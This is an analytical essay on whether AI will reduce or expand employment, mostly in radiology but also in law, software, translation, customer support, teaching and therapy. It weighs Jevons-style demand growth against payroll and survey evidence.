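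Ageing explains less of the growth in imaging than people assume. Hall (2025) reports an estimate that Americans aged 65 and over account for about 30 per cent of imaging, so each has roughly twice as many scans as a younger person. But Diagnostic Imaging's *Forecasting Supply and Demand in Radiology in 2055* describes a projection in which CT use grows 25.1 per cent over thirty years, with 17.1 points from population growth and 6.2 from ageing. That is about 0.7 per cent a year, while the 31 per cent rise since 2018 is about 4 per cent a year, so most of the recent growth came from doctors ordering more scans for similar patients.

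In the emergency department of one large medical centre, for example, CT scans of the blood vessels for patients with headache or dizziness rose 67 per cent in five years, according to the American College of Radiology. The share that found an abnormality fell from an initial 71 in 422, evidently because doctors were scanning patients at lower risk.

Payers also increase imaging volume. German researchers expect radiologists to have more mammograms to read because guidelines now recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

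### The switch from film

Radiology has been through a large productivity gain before. Around 2000, hospitals replaced film with digital images that radiologists could view on a screen. In the year after Vancouver General Hospital made the change, productivity rose 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT, though faster scanners arrived at about the same time. The typical wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38.

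In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, more than enough to absorb the 27 per cent gain. CT volume would have had to about double to absorb a 98 per cent gain, and it was growing faster than imaging as a whole. Doctors began sending ordinary trauma patients for whole-body CT, which they had previously reserved for exceptional cases. Shorter waits presumably encouraged this, so the case for a Jevons effect is fairly good, but insurers were also paying generously for scans.

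Outpatient CT and MRI use grew about 15 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 but did not grow from 2005 to 2009, according to *National trends in advanced outpatient diagnostic imaging utilization*. Congress cut Medicare's fees for scans outside hospitals starting in 2007, two years after growth had stopped, so the cut can't have started the slowdown, though it may have prolonged it.

A weak job market followed. By about 2010 newly trained radiologists were struggling to find jobs, and the trouble lasted until around the middle of the decade. Flat volume and faster reading could explain this, but so could the recession, because older radiologists who had lost savings put off retiring. The number of radiologists never fell, and the weak market mainly hurt people looking for their first job. Anyone watching for AI's effect should therefore look at openings for new radiologists before headcount.

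### Radiologists, signatures and technologists

Residency programmes offered 1,090 radiology posts in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025, a rise of 33 per cent. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a record 1,478 posts in 2026, counted slightly differently, but fewer applicants. Medicare's residency caps slow this growth but do not stop it.

Additional training posts produced few extra radiologists because more radiologists were leaving. The share who left the workforce each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022. At the 2022 rate, a workforce of 38,000 loses about 950 radiologists a year and gains some 1,400, so it grows by 1.2 per cent. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* forecasts 47,119 radiologists in 2055 if training posts stay flat, which implies even slower growth.

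Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. American regulators also ask much more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor. Malpractice insurers may be the harder obstacle to software reading scans alone. Works in Progress quotes standard contract terms that cover only readings a physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

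The physician who signs the report does not have to be a radiologist. In 2022 other clinicians interpreted 27.9 per cent of imaging for patients in traditional Medicare, according to *Imaging market share analysis*. Radiologists read 97 per cent of CT scans but only a third of ultrasounds. If AI made emergency doctors confident enough to sign plain X-rays, patients would get results sooner and radiologists would lose that work, even with the signature rule still in force.

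A shortage of radiologic technologists, who position patients and run the scanners, also limits the number of scans. In a 2025 survey of department managers, 19.4 per cent of CT technologist posts and 17.4 per cent of MRI posts were vacant, both up from 2023 (AuntMinnie, *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments*). The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, some 600 fewer than a labour market its size would normally have, and employers there made roughly one hire for every four adverts (Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*).

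Radiologists currently seem to limit output more than technologists do, since the time between taking a scan and reading it has lengthened. If AI let radiologists do the same work in 23 per cent fewer hours, they could read 30 per cent more scans in their current hours. Filling every vacant CT post would let technologists take at most 24 per cent more scans, so the delay would shift from reading scans to taking them. AI that shortens the scan itself might reduce that delay.

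A shortage doesn't guarantee hiring where budgets are capped. In Britain, 36 per cent of NHS radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19 per cent in 2024, despite long delays in cancer diagnosis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*.

### Did AI raise the demand for radiologists?

Works in Progress ends its account with the line "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become". That is true of the past decade, but it is weak as a claim about cause, because none of the ways AI could have created the extra work appears in the data.

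Prices didn't fall enough to matter, and waits didn't get shorter, which is the big difference from the switch from film. AI may have kept waits from growing even longer, but that is not the same as attracting new patients. Radiologist numbers grew by about 1 per cent a year, which is roughly what training and retirements allow, however many hospitals want to hire.

Causation may also run the other way. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a market report in which the shortage of radiologists pushes hospitals to buy AI. If so, the busiest departments would have the most AI even if AI had no effect on demand. MedScout has a commercial interest in this market, but the explanation is hard to fault.

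Software does make work for radiologists in one way, by leading to more procedures. In 2001 Medicare began paying about 7 dollars extra per mammogram for computer-aided detection, and by 2010 clinics used it on roughly 74 per cent of mammograms. In one large study, clinics that adopted it did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancers. Newer tools could add work that is more useful. The Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* lists software that tracks patients due another scan among the tools that pay for themselves, because the hospital can bill for the scan.

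Better data could settle the question, and the most useful would be each hospital's adoption date for each tool, with monthly scans, radiologist hours and reading delays before and after. Comparing adopters with other hospitals wouldn't be enough if the busiest ones adopt first. Medicare's payment decisions could help with this problem, since MedScout's report also concludes that reimbursement determines which tools spread. When Medicare starts paying for a tool, hospitals adopt it for a reason unrelated to their own staffing, and researchers could see whether scans and hiring rise afterwards.

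Comparing types of scan would also help. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of radiology AI models, while spine and thyroid imaging have few. If AI creates demand, the number of scans should have grown faster in areas with many models than for similar scans elsewhere, and the minutes a radiologist spends on each scan should have fallen first. Growth with no fall in minutes per scan would point to another cause.

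### Who keeps the gain

Even if radiologists keep their jobs, they may not share in the savings from AI. Ruthven and Agten (2025) argue in *AI productivity will not benefit employed radiologists* that employers, investors and software vendors will take most of them. They point out that a shortage, which many radiologists regard as protection, makes automation more profitable by making radiologists expensive. Practice ownership is also shifting towards investors. Between 2012 and 2024, radiologists' share fell from 63 to 46 per cent, while private equity's rose from 1 to 13 per cent.

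The mechanism is sound where fees are fixed, because the practice keeps the saving. A partner gets a share after paying for the software, while a salaried radiologist has to bargain for one. Bargaining seems to be working for now, given the 9 per cent pay rise, so the forecast has not come true yet. It should be tested when vacancies fall.

Their argument about jobs is weaker. They take MASAI to mean that one radiologist with AI can do the work of two, but that would require a 50 per cent cut in reading workload. MASAI found 44 per cent, and the result applies only where two people read each image. They also place radiology near the top of Bessen's inverted U, where further productivity gains start to reduce employment. The weak job market after 2005 shows that this can happen, but imaging volume then started growing again, so a flat period does not necessarily mean that radiology has reached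 the top of the curve.

### A range for 2031

Headcount five years from now can be estimated from four assumptions.

- There are 38,000 radiologists today and hospitals want 6 per cent more.
- Training and departures allow growth of at most 6 per cent by 2031.
- Price has no effect on volume.
- Volume grows either 0.7 per cent a year, from population and ageing alone, or 4 per cent, the recent pace.

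If volume grows 4 per cent a year, it rises 22 per cent in five years. If AI also saves 23 per cent of hours, the work needs 1.22 × 0.77, or 0.94 of today's hours. Adding the 6 per cent shortage brings that to 0.99, so headcount would fall by about 1 per cent.

| Hours saved per scan | Headcount, volume +0.7% a year | Headcount, volume +4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5%: drafted reports as measured, in half of practices | +4% | +6%, limited by training |
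| 12%: all Langlotz's tools, every scan signed, half of practices | −3% | +6%, limited by training |
| 23%: the same tools in every practice | −15% | −1% |
| 33%: AI also clears many X-rays and mammograms alone | −26% | −14% |

The estimates range from a 26 per cent loss to a 6 per cent gain, and the range would be wider with Langlotz's upper estimate of 49 per cent. Hospitals adopt slowly and the signature rule is still in force, so the most likely result for 2031 is between a 3 per cent loss and a 6 per cent gain. This guess depends more on adoption and law than on software. AI is improving quickly, and if Medicare began paying for scans that no physician had read, the bottom row would become realistic within a few years.

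Langlotz is more optimistic and expects growing volume to more than offset the 33 per cent saving. He cites a near doubling of cross-sectional scans (mainly CT and MRI) over the past decade. But offsetting the saving in five years would require all imaging to grow 49 per cent, or 8.3 per cent a year, and even a full doubling in ten years is only 7.2 per cent a year. His conclusion holds if practices adopt only some of the tools, which he thinks likely.

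These figures assume that hours per radiologist stay the same. If overworked radiologists used part of the time saved to work shorter weeks, headcount would fall less than total hours worked. A 5 per cent shorter week would reduce the 15 per cent headcount loss in the third row to about 11 per cent.

The outlook for the imaging department as a whole is better. The US has roughly 260,000 imaging technologists, and AI saves little of their time, so their employment should follow the number of scans. Even if scan volume grows slowly, employers would want about 9,000 more technologists by 2031, nearly as many as the 10,000 radiologist jobs lost in the table's worst case. Displaced radiologists are unlikely to want those jobs, and hospitals already can't fill their current technologist openings.

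## Law, software, translation, customer support, teaching and therapy compared

People who doubt that AI will shrink service jobs often cite bank tellers. Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s. By Bessen's figures, a typical city branch had about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened 43 per cent more of them in cities, and the total number of tellers kept rising. In *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, an essay in *NYU Law Review Online*, Chang (2026) offers this history as a guide to what will happen to lawyers.

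With 65% as many tellers in each branch and 1.43 times as many branches, a bank has 93% as many tellers as before. New city branches made up for most of the lost jobs, but something else must explain the growth in teller employment. Cash machines also didn't cause all of the new branches, because Congress let banks open branches across state lines in 1994.

The growth in teller jobs also ended. The United States had about 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s. By 2023 they were nearly 5 per cent of the more than 7 million people working in American financial services, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Introducing*, or about 350,000. A cash machine took over one of a teller's tasks, and each branch still needed people for the others. Banking by phone meant customers no longer had to visit a branch, so banks needed fewer branches and fewer people in each. Anyone who uses tellers as a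 precedent for AI has to say whether AI is more like the cash machine or banking by phone, and the answer differs between services.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best current evidence on jobs outside hospitals comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026, updated in August) follows firms that used ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could speed up. Customer service agents, software developers and paralegals are in the most exposed group, lawyers are in the second, and most schoolteachers and counsellors are in the third.

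Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, so the loss is easy to miss in layoff figures.

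Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured this using Anthropic's classification of conversations with its model Claude, which separates uses that replace a person's work from uses that help with it. When they accounted for both kinds of use at once, only the replacing kind was associated with lower employment among young workers.

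The total effect is still small. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and employment of all ages in the most exposed group grew by 4 per cent, against 6 per cent overall. The researchers call their findings descriptive, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. When they adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from about 18 points to 9. Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic, and the first part of their relative decline only reversed that boom. In the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey, the gap by 2024 was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample over the same period.

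Employers have also changed what jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American job adverts up to June 2025 and found that advertised work became less exposed to AI from late 2023. About 52 per cent of the change came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, and 39 per cent from dropping exposed tasks from the jobs they kept advertising. The number of people in an occupation can therefore stay steady while their work changes a lot.

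### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll records, the shortfall comes from people whom employers never hired.

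The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that office jobs would have kept growing at their old pace. The report's researchers warn that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) gives another reason to doubt the larger figure. Gan scored more than 19,000 job tasks by whether the worker produces something or judges it, and found that white-collar occupations made up mostly of producing have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no change in the pattern after 2022. If office work was already slowing for older reasons, projecting the trend from 2005 in a straight line overstates AI's effect.

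### How much the null results rule out

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reviews several other studies that found no clear effect of AI on employment. One Danish study linked workers' use of chatbots to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. Fruits and Stout conclude that the evidence gives little support to regulation that assumes widespread displacement.

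Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large a job loss these studies could have missed. They used surveys in which American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their total hours, or about 0.36 of an hour for each hour of use. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation that did 10 per cent of its work with AI would have lost roughly 3.6 per cent of its jobs.

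They then re-ran a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, using the government's monthly household survey. The confidence interval reached 0.39, just above the 0.36 that full displacement would produce. When they re-ran an earlier study by Chandar, the interval reached 0.45, and full displacement would produce 0.35. Both results are therefore compatible with no job losses and with employers having converted every saved hour into a lost job.

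Full displacement would so far mean the loss of only 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of jobs. Among roughly 150 million workers, that is 2 to 3.3 million jobs, more than the whole Burning Glass shortfall. Meng and Chen's calculation assumes that every occupation responds in the same way to an hour of AI use, and they made some of their choices after seeing the results. The general point still holds despite these weaknesses, because workers' reported savings are too small for a household survey to detect reliably. A third comparison, based on a survey of employers, would need roughly four to eight times as much data to shrink its margin of error by the 51 to 64 per cent required to rule out full displacement. A finding of "no detectable effect" is therefore weak evidence that jobs are safe in any one of the six services below.

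### Six services in order

The table ranks the services from most to least likely to have output grow by more than the labour AI saves. The employment column gives the latest US figures for each occupation, most of which are older than the payroll data.

| Service | Who pays | Can the price fall? | Evidence on demand | Legal limits on supply | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Insurers, public programmes, some patients | Little, because the session itself takes most of the time | Waiting lists; price elasticity of 0.26 | Licences; some states bar AI from giving therapy | Nearly 500,000 counsellors in 2024, and growing |
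| Law | Businesses, households, legal aid | Yes, for routine work | Large unmet need, mostly among people who can't pay | In most states only lawyers may give legal advice | 865,000 lawyers in 2024; record hiring of that year's graduates |
| Software | Businesses | Yes, and quickly | Probably strong, but nobody has measured it | None | Developers aged 22 to 25 down nearly 20% by mid-2025; older ones steady or up |
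| Teaching | Governments | No, the budget sets it | Follows the number of pupils | Licences and class-size limits | About 3.2 million in state schools, roughly steady |
| Translation | Businesses, public bodies | It already has | More text translated, less of it by people | Few, except in courts and hospitals | Freelance demand for writing and translation down 20–50% |
| Customer support | The company that made the sale | Customers usually pay nothing | Nobody wants more reasons to call | Almost none | 2.8 million in 2024; official forecast of a 5% fall by 2034 |

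### Therapy

Therapy ranks first mainly because AI saves little of a therapist's time. If software halved note-writing time, therapists would need only about 9 per cent more clients to keep the same hours, and a clinic with a waiting list already has them. Lower prices would attract few more clients, given the price elasticity of 0.26 that Ellis and colleagues estimated, so insurance coverage matters more. In January 2024 Medicare began paying mental health counsellors directly, which gave older patients many more therapists to choose from. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of counsellors to grow 17 per cent between 2024 and 2034.

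The danger is that clients go to a chatbot instead. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave a chatbot called Therabot to adults with depression, anxiety or signs of an eating disorder. Those with depression reported an average 51 per cent fall in symptoms, well beyond the change in a comparison group waiting for access. If a chatbot serves the people on a clinic's waiting list well, the list gets shorter and the clinic has less reason to hire therapists. Some people will still want a human, as Imas expects, but nobody has measured how many.

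The prediction that therapists will gain jobs is an inference, though the small saving per session can almost be calculated directly. Consistent with this, the data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used show that mental health social workers are among the occupations where people least often hand a task over to Claude.

### Law

The unmet need for legal help is very large on paper. Low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, such as evictions and custody disputes, and the legal aid groups that Congress funds turn away about half of the requests they receive. Chang argues that AI will bring out this hidden demand and leave lawyers with more work than before.

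The argument fails for poor households, as Chang partly concedes, because a family in poverty may not be able to afford a lawyer even if the fee drops from 250 dollars an hour to 25. Legal aid groups would have to pay instead. In Chang's own example, AI cuts the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80 per cent, so a clinic can represent five tenants for the cost of one. Each case takes a fifth of the hours, so the total hours stay the same. The tenants gain a great deal, but the clinic employs as many lawyers as before, as happened in the health service under a fixed budget. The number of lawyers would grow only if donors or Congress gave more money.

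The case is better for lawyers who work for businesses, because legal work can create more legal work. After the Lexis database sped up case law searches in 1973, lawyers searched more thoroughly and courts came to expect it. Word processors made documents longer. Software for searching electronic documents led lawyers to demand and review far more of them, and Bessen found that paralegal jobs grew as the software spread. A lawsuit also has two sides, so when one firm drafts a brief cheaply, the other has to answer it. Chang adds that governments may write more rules once complying with them costs less. This is speculative, but translation and customer support lack such a mechanism.

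In a randomized trial that Fruits and Stout describe, law students with AI finished complex assignments 50 to 130 per cent faster, or in 33 to 57 per cent less time. If lawyers spend 40 per cent of their hours on that kind of work, a 45 per cent saving on it frees 18 per cent of all their hours, and the profession needs 22 per cent more work to stay the same size. Clients billed by the hour get the saving at once, unless the firm raises its rates. Whether they would then buy 22 per cent more work is unknown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of lawyers to grow by 4 per cent in the decade to 2034.

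Rules on legal practice determine who would serve the households that now go without legal help. Most American states let only lawyers give legal advice or own law firms, though at least a dozen, including Utah and Arizona, have begun to relax or reconsider these rules. A 2003 British study found that specialists without a law degree often did better than lawyers on routine matters, which suggests that relaxing the rules is fairly safe. Doing so would help these households, but much of the new work would go to advisers and software. Strict rules would keep the work for lawyers, but at a price most of these households can't pay, so neither approach looks like a large source of jobs for lawyers.

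Chang argues that any threat from AI would already show in employment, and cites the 93.4 per cent of 2024 law graduates who found jobs within ten months, the highest rate on record. But large firms choose many of their recruits about two years before they start, and the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11 to 30 per cent only in 2024, so those graduates got their offers too early to test the claim. Lawyers' jobs look fairly safe for some years, though this judgement rests more on reasoning than on data. Paralegals are in a weaker position because they do more of the work that AI takes over.

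### Software

Developers using an AI assistant finished 26 per cent more tasks a week in three field experiments with nearly 5,000 people, so each task took about 21 per cent less time. Today's tools can take on whole tasks, so the saving is probably much larger now. Companies could plausibly want enough extra software to offset it, because they keep lists of programs they would like but can't afford, and programmers don't need a licence. Spending on computing has also risen for decades as processing power got cheaper, but that spending includes machines, so it doesn't show that programmers' hours respond in the same way.

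The first version of *Canaries*, from August 2025, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held steady or grew. Base pay rose slightly faster for young developers who had jobs than for older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of the young developers still employed.

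Technology firms had other reasons to hire less. They had recruited heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose in 2022, and in the same year a tax change stopped American firms from deducting software development costs immediately. When the payroll team removed computer occupations from the data, they found almost the same gap for young workers in the remaining occupations. This supports their general result, but it can't show how much of the fall among young developers is due to AI.

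The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of software developers and testers to grow by 15 per cent between 2024 and 2034, though its mistaken forecast for medical transcriptionists is a reason for caution. Employment has fallen for beginners in the data, but the cause is somewhat uncertain. Predictions for the occupation as a whole rely on reasoning, and they could change within a few years if companies come to trust AI to check code as well as write it.

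### Teaching

State schools don't sell lessons, so making lessons cheaper brings in no more pupils. The number of teachers depends on the number of children, the class size limit and what the government will pay. Florida's constitution limits core classes to 18 pupils up to third grade, 22 up to eighth grade and 25 in high school. With 1,000 high school pupils and a limit of 25, a school needs 40 teachers teaching at any moment, even if software marks the homework. If the state raised the limit to 28, the school would need 36.

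AI has saved teachers little time so far. In a trial in England, science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide cut their lesson planning time by 31 per cent, or 25 minutes a week, which is less than 1 per cent of a 50-hour week. Teachers will probably spend the time they save on their pupils or take it as free time.

American schools had about 22 pupils for each teacher in 1970 and about 15 in the early 2020s, so for half a century governments have used extra money to hire more teachers per child. Falling birth rates now reduce the demand for teachers, and the government expects state schools to have 5 per cent fewer pupils in 2031 than in 2022. Teaching jobs are safer from AI than software jobs, but teaching ranks below software in the table because its output can't grow much. This verdict rests on well-documented rules and pupil numbers, but the politics are uncertain, since a government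 short of money could cite AI as a reason to allow larger classes.

### Translation

Machine translation has been cheap for years, so there is a longer record of AI's effects on translators than on most other occupations. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes at Oxford compared American regions that adopted machine translation at different speeds, and estimated in 2025 that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translators by 2023 without it. Language models seem to have sped up the loss. Demand on freelance websites for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent, according to research cited in *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026).

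Stevens works at Ramp, a company that manages businesses' spending, and used its records of thousands of firms. The share of the firms' spending that went to freelance websites fell from 0.66 per cent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85 per cent. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar cut from spending on them was accompanied by only 3 cents more spent on AI, compared with 30 cents in the next most reliant group.

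These figures cover all freelance work, and they probably overstate the switch to AI. Stevens included only firms that were paying freelancers in early 2022, and some would have finished their projects and stopped paying by 2025 even without AI. Even so, a saving of 70 to 97 cents on the dollar should increase demand sharply if buyers respond to price at all. It probably has, since people now translate web pages and emails that nobody would have paid a translator for, but machines do nearly all of that extra work.

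Translators who keep their work may do well. In an experiment with 300 professionals, those with better AI models worked faster, produced better translations and earned more per minute. The law also protects some translation work. In 2024 the federal health department told hospitals to have a qualified person check machine translations of critical text, similar to the sign-off rules that slow AI in medicine. Ordinary commercial text has no such protection, and the conclusion that AI reduces translators' work is based on data.

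### Customer support

Customer support usually brings a company no revenue. Agents at a large firm resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour with an AI assistant, so each problem took 13 per cent less time. This lowers the company's costs, but a cheaper helpline doesn't make customers' washing machines break down more often. Some firms may answer calls they used to leave in a queue, or offer help at night, but AI is likely to handle most of that work too.

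In 2025 Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were answering customers. Salesforce has since announced 1,000 more entry-level jobs to build its AI systems, according to Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*. A company can expand overall this way, but laid-off support agents seldom get the new jobs. Salesforce also sells the AI agents, so Benioff's example is partly an advertisement.

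Of the six services, customer support has the clearest case for expecting fewer jobs. It is in the most exposed group in the payroll data, and people who use Claude for this kind of work mostly delegate the task to it. The measured productivity gain and the payroll records both support that expectation, and because customers pay no price for support, a price cut can't lead them to use more of it.

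### Slok's forecast for law, consulting and finance

In April 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, predicted that as AI makes legal, consulting and financial services cheaper, clients will buy so much more of them that the number of firms and workers in these fields will grow. He calls this the Jevons employment effect. He cites record numbers of new businesses in the United States and a fall in youth unemployment from 9.2 per cent in September 2025 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026.

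The number of new businesses is a poor measure of professional jobs, because a graduate who starts a company with AI may be using it instead of hiring an accountant or a lawyer. Angelo makes a similar objection and adds that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew. Even if Slok's forecast holds for an industry, it could be wrong for many of the people who work in it.

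Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services together produce more than 40 per cent of American output. They have kept growing since late 2022 while losing jobs, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). That is the opposite of Slok's effect, although companies correcting their pandemic hiring would produce the same pattern. Payroll records fit his argument better, with employment of people aged 35 to 49 in jobs exposed to AI up about 10 per cent. But that sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which grow faster than the economy.

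Slok's own research doesn't show the effect either. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable change in employment where people use AI most. Real wage growth in those jobs was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023. The largest falls were among the lowest paid, and top earners saw no significant change. They interpret this as firms keeping the gains from AI by paying workers less. If so, clients don't get the lower prices that Slok's forecast depends on. The wage result is disputed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other jobs, and a Vanguard report found faster wage growth in the hundred or so most exposed occupations.

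In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) also think the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But they expect much of the growth to come from elsewhere, in health care, construction and management, and much of the decline to be in office support and sales. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and about 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential.

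Consulting and finance have no equivalent of the two-sided lawsuit, except where traders compete against one another, and households don't need them on the scale that they need legal help. Nobody has measured how much more advice clients would buy at a lower price, so Slok's forecast for these fields rests on an analogy with coal. The fall in office jobs since 2023 has been measured, though its cause is not yet clear.
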